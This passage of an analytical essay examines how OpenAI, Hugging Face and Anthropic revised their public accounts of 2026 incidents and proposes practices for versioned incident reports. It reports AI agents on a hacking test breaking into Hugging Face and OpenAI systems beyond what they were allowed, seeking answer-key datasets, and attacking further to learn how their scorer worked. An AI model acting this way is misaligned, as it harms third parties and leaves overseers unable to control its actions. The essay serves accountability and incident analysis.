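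OpenAI also said in July that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This assurance covered only that incident and only models planned for release. In August the company disclosed that agents running on another internal model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's package store, Artifactory, on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, although the company said it was a distinct model with different later training and was not intended for release.

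OpenAI's account of the motive changed more. On 21 July it wrote that "all evidence" suggested the agents were fixed on finding a solution to the test. In its August blog post, it explained that most agents already had the correct "flag", the secret text that proves an attack has worked, because they had found a shortcut for generating it. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. The version of the scorer OpenAI used made no such check, and the agents gained nothing. This explanation is close to what Wijk and colleagues concluded. Yet in the technical report, published the same day as the blog post, OpenAI still described the agents as looking for solutions online and gave much less space to their interest in the scorer.

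Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face giving the same early explanation, but qualifying it with "as far as we were able to infer". Hugging Face had less evidence about the agents' reasoning than OpenAI did, and was more careful about what its evidence could support. If OpenAI had used similar wording in July, its later account would have looked like an ordinary refinement.

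Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. According to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not say what they were. OpenAI's own timeline now supports Reuters' main point, since Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. Such a vague denial is hard to assess, because the company may have been disputing a minor detail.

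At the Black Hat conference on 5 August, OpenAI described how, in May, agents had begun leaving messages and reaching the internet. Willison's timeline of the talk lists these actions but doesn't mention staff noticing them. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen some of this activity in late May and that responders had traced a scan to the agents on 27 June. The public therefore learned about the agents' actions before it learned that employees had known of some of them. The order may have an innocent explanation, since logs are quicker to check than people's recollections, but the facts disclosed later were also more embarrassing.

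The new descriptions of the model were reassuring, but the four other accounts and the early warnings made OpenAI look worse, so deliberate narrative management is less likely to explain the whole series of changes. However, OpenAI marked the changes poorly. In its 26 August update, it directs readers to the new findings without listing which July statements they replace, so readers have to compare several documents to find out.

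Even the page's list of updates is incomplete. In early August the page opened with an undated paragraph in which OpenAI promised a technical report in the coming weeks. OpenAI had removed the paragraph by 9 September. Its wording closely matches a statement that Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July, so it probably dates from about then. Removing it after the report came out was harmless, but readers can no longer see from the page when OpenAI made the promise.

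Comparing successive versions of the technical report cannot reveal information that is missing from all of them. For example, Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge whether the company had told the agents clearly enough what was off limits.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic revise their accounts

Hugging Face also edited its account. In late July, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarised the company's detailed report as saying that agents had accessed five datasets "holding solutions" to two hacking tests. By 3 August, Hugging Face said only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to those tests. This wording is weaker, which is appropriate if nobody had checked that every file was an answer key.

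Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists other corrections. On 30 July Hugging Face clarified that the academics who maintain ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had no part in running OpenAI's version. It also corrected the duration. The whole recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half. Someone estimating how much data the agents could have taken would need the shorter figure.

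Another edit concerned Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Agents had taken over an insecure program that a customer was running on Modal. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its post to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The correction was fair to Modal, and OpenAI later gave the same account.

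The top of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives only the original publication date, 27 July, and doesn't mention the later edits. The edits were probably not secret, because the top of the page also links to the post's file on GitHub, which normally keeps a dated copy of every change. A programmer would know to look there, but few other readers would.

In late November, Hugging Face's first notice, published on 16 July, still said that nobody knew which AI model the attacker had used, and it had no note pointing to the answer. It is right to preserve the original text, because it shows what the company knew when it published the notice. But someone who arrives from a search engine could take it as current.

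Anthropic's account changed because the company searched more of its records. It disclosed three break-ins by Claude models in July and raised the count to four in August. It then searched more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as in its first search.

This revision does well on the five questions. It made Anthropic look worse, and the company explained how it had missed the fourth case. Anthropic also published the size of each search, so readers could see how much it had not examined for the July count. Companies that report a number of incidents should always say where they looked.

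An organization can also give different accounts to different readers at the same time. Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research differed in this way. A change log would not have revealed the difference, because the public text had not changed.

### What lawyers do to the record

Legal privilege can make an account impossible to check, even when nobody has altered it or destroyed evidence. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers handling cyberattacks often discourage forensic firms from writing down their findings. If a firm gives its first explanation by phone and changes its mind a week later, an investigator has no earlier version to compare with the new one, and cannot find out when the explanation changed or who objected to it.

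In principle, attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that employees cannot refuse to say what they did merely because they told the company's lawyer about it. An opponent in a lawsuit can still question an engineer about an alert, but has to know which engineer to ask, and by then she may remember the alert less well than when she spoke to the lawyer.

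The lawyers' caution has some basis in experience. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, a judge ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers the report by Mandiant, the forensic firm it had hired. The bank's claim to privilege was weaker because it already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

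OpenAI's technical report contains a sign of this kind of arrangement. The company wrote that outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike, were key partners in its response. That description supports a claim that the experts' communications are privileged. Elsewhere, OpenAI said that CrowdStrike and other advisers had checked its main findings and helped to identify improvements, which sounds more like ordinary business work. CrowdStrike may have done both jobs, perhaps under separate agreements. Nothing public shows that OpenAI used privilege to hide a finding, but outsiders cannot tell whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any part of the published account.

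OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to be careful. On 3 August Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. Most offences under the Act depend on what someone knew or intended, so OpenAI's statement that the models' actions were "unintended", which is true on the available evidence, also has legal value.

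Lawyers can also argue that privilege helps make investigations accurate. Investigators need to be able to suggest an explanation, test it and drop it if it is wrong, and they might suggest fewer if every draft could become an exhibit in court. A client also needs to be able to ask a lawyer frankly whether it has broken the law.

These arguments support keeping legal advice and some working drafts private, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the engineers' findings from the people who have to repair the system. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already reduces one risk of making repairs, since a plaintiff generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent. But many courts do not extend this protection to the report that led to the improvements, so lawyers still have a reason to leave recommendations out of it.

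A company could separate its factual record of a failure from its legal advice. Engineers would keep a dated record of events, sources and repairs as part of their ordinary job. Lawyers would use that record to write private advice about liability, but would not edit it. The company would give up some legal protection for the engineers' record, but its staff could use the account and outsiders could check it.

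### How to publish and revise a report

Under Annex 13, the country investigating a serious air accident normally sends out a preliminary report within 30 days. The report covers the basic facts and does not have to give a cause. The country should also release the final report within 12 months if possible, and make a public statement on progress at each anniversary of the accident if the work takes longer. An AI company could begin by publishing what happened, who was affected and what the company has not yet checked. Leaving motives and causes until later would make corrections less embarrassing and therefore easier to publish.

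A report should also show how certain each statement is. Dubach suggests four labels, which the table applies to the July attack.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Named evidence supports it | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers |
| Assessed | A named source is interpreting the evidence | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked |
| Unknown | Investigators have not established it | Who approved restarting the tests on 7 July |
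| Corrected | A later, dated statement replaces an earlier one | Agents were inside Hugging Face for two and a half days, not four and a half |

Labels do not help if a sentence goes beyond its evidence. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it had released, but the agents had obtained permission to change some of its code. A report that gave only the first fact could lead readers to think the code had never been at risk. Similarly, Hugging Face identified no customer content as accessed beyond the five datasets, but the agents had also reached an internal database, passwords and private code.

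Before publishing a final report on an air accident, investigators must send a draft to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators then either amend the draft or, if the commenting country wishes, attach its comments to the report. Attached comments are limited to specific technical disagreements. Readers can then see, for example, that the United States disputes a finding about a Boeing aircraft, and judge the argument for themselves.

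Investigators of AI incidents could publish more than Annex 13 requires. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had changed their report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but readers cannot see which passages changed. A published table of comments and replies would show this. It would have to leave out some security details, and the company might comment less freely if its objections would be public, though that may be a benefit when it objects only to the tone.

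Every published version should have a number and a date, and old versions should stay online, so that anyone who quotes the account can say which text they read. News reports give at least three publication dates for Hugging Face's detailed report (27, 28 and 29 July). A short log of changes would help too, with entries such as "Version 1.2, 30 July: replaced 'holding solutions' because we have not verified the files' contents." Each old page should also link to the current one, which Hugging Face's first notice did not do.

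Finally, someone must be able to reopen the findings. Annex 13 requires the investigating country to reopen a closed investigation if significant new evidence appears. In the United States, a party to an NTSB investigation, or someone else with a direct interest, can ask the board to reconsider its findings by presenting new evidence or showing that it made a mistake. Without such a procedure, a correction may depend on years of campaigning. The first Hillsborough inquests returned verdicts of accidental death in 1991. The High Court quashed them in 2012, after the panel's report, and a new jury found in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

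OpenAI's technical report gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that the company's agents wrote to an outside platform. Someone should re-examine that date, because Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller has presented evidence of files sent to Hugging Face by 13 May. If his evidence is sound, the true date is almost two weeks earlier. A formal procedure would let him submit the evidence, set a deadline for OpenAI to reply, and require the company to correct the date or publish its reasons for keeping it.
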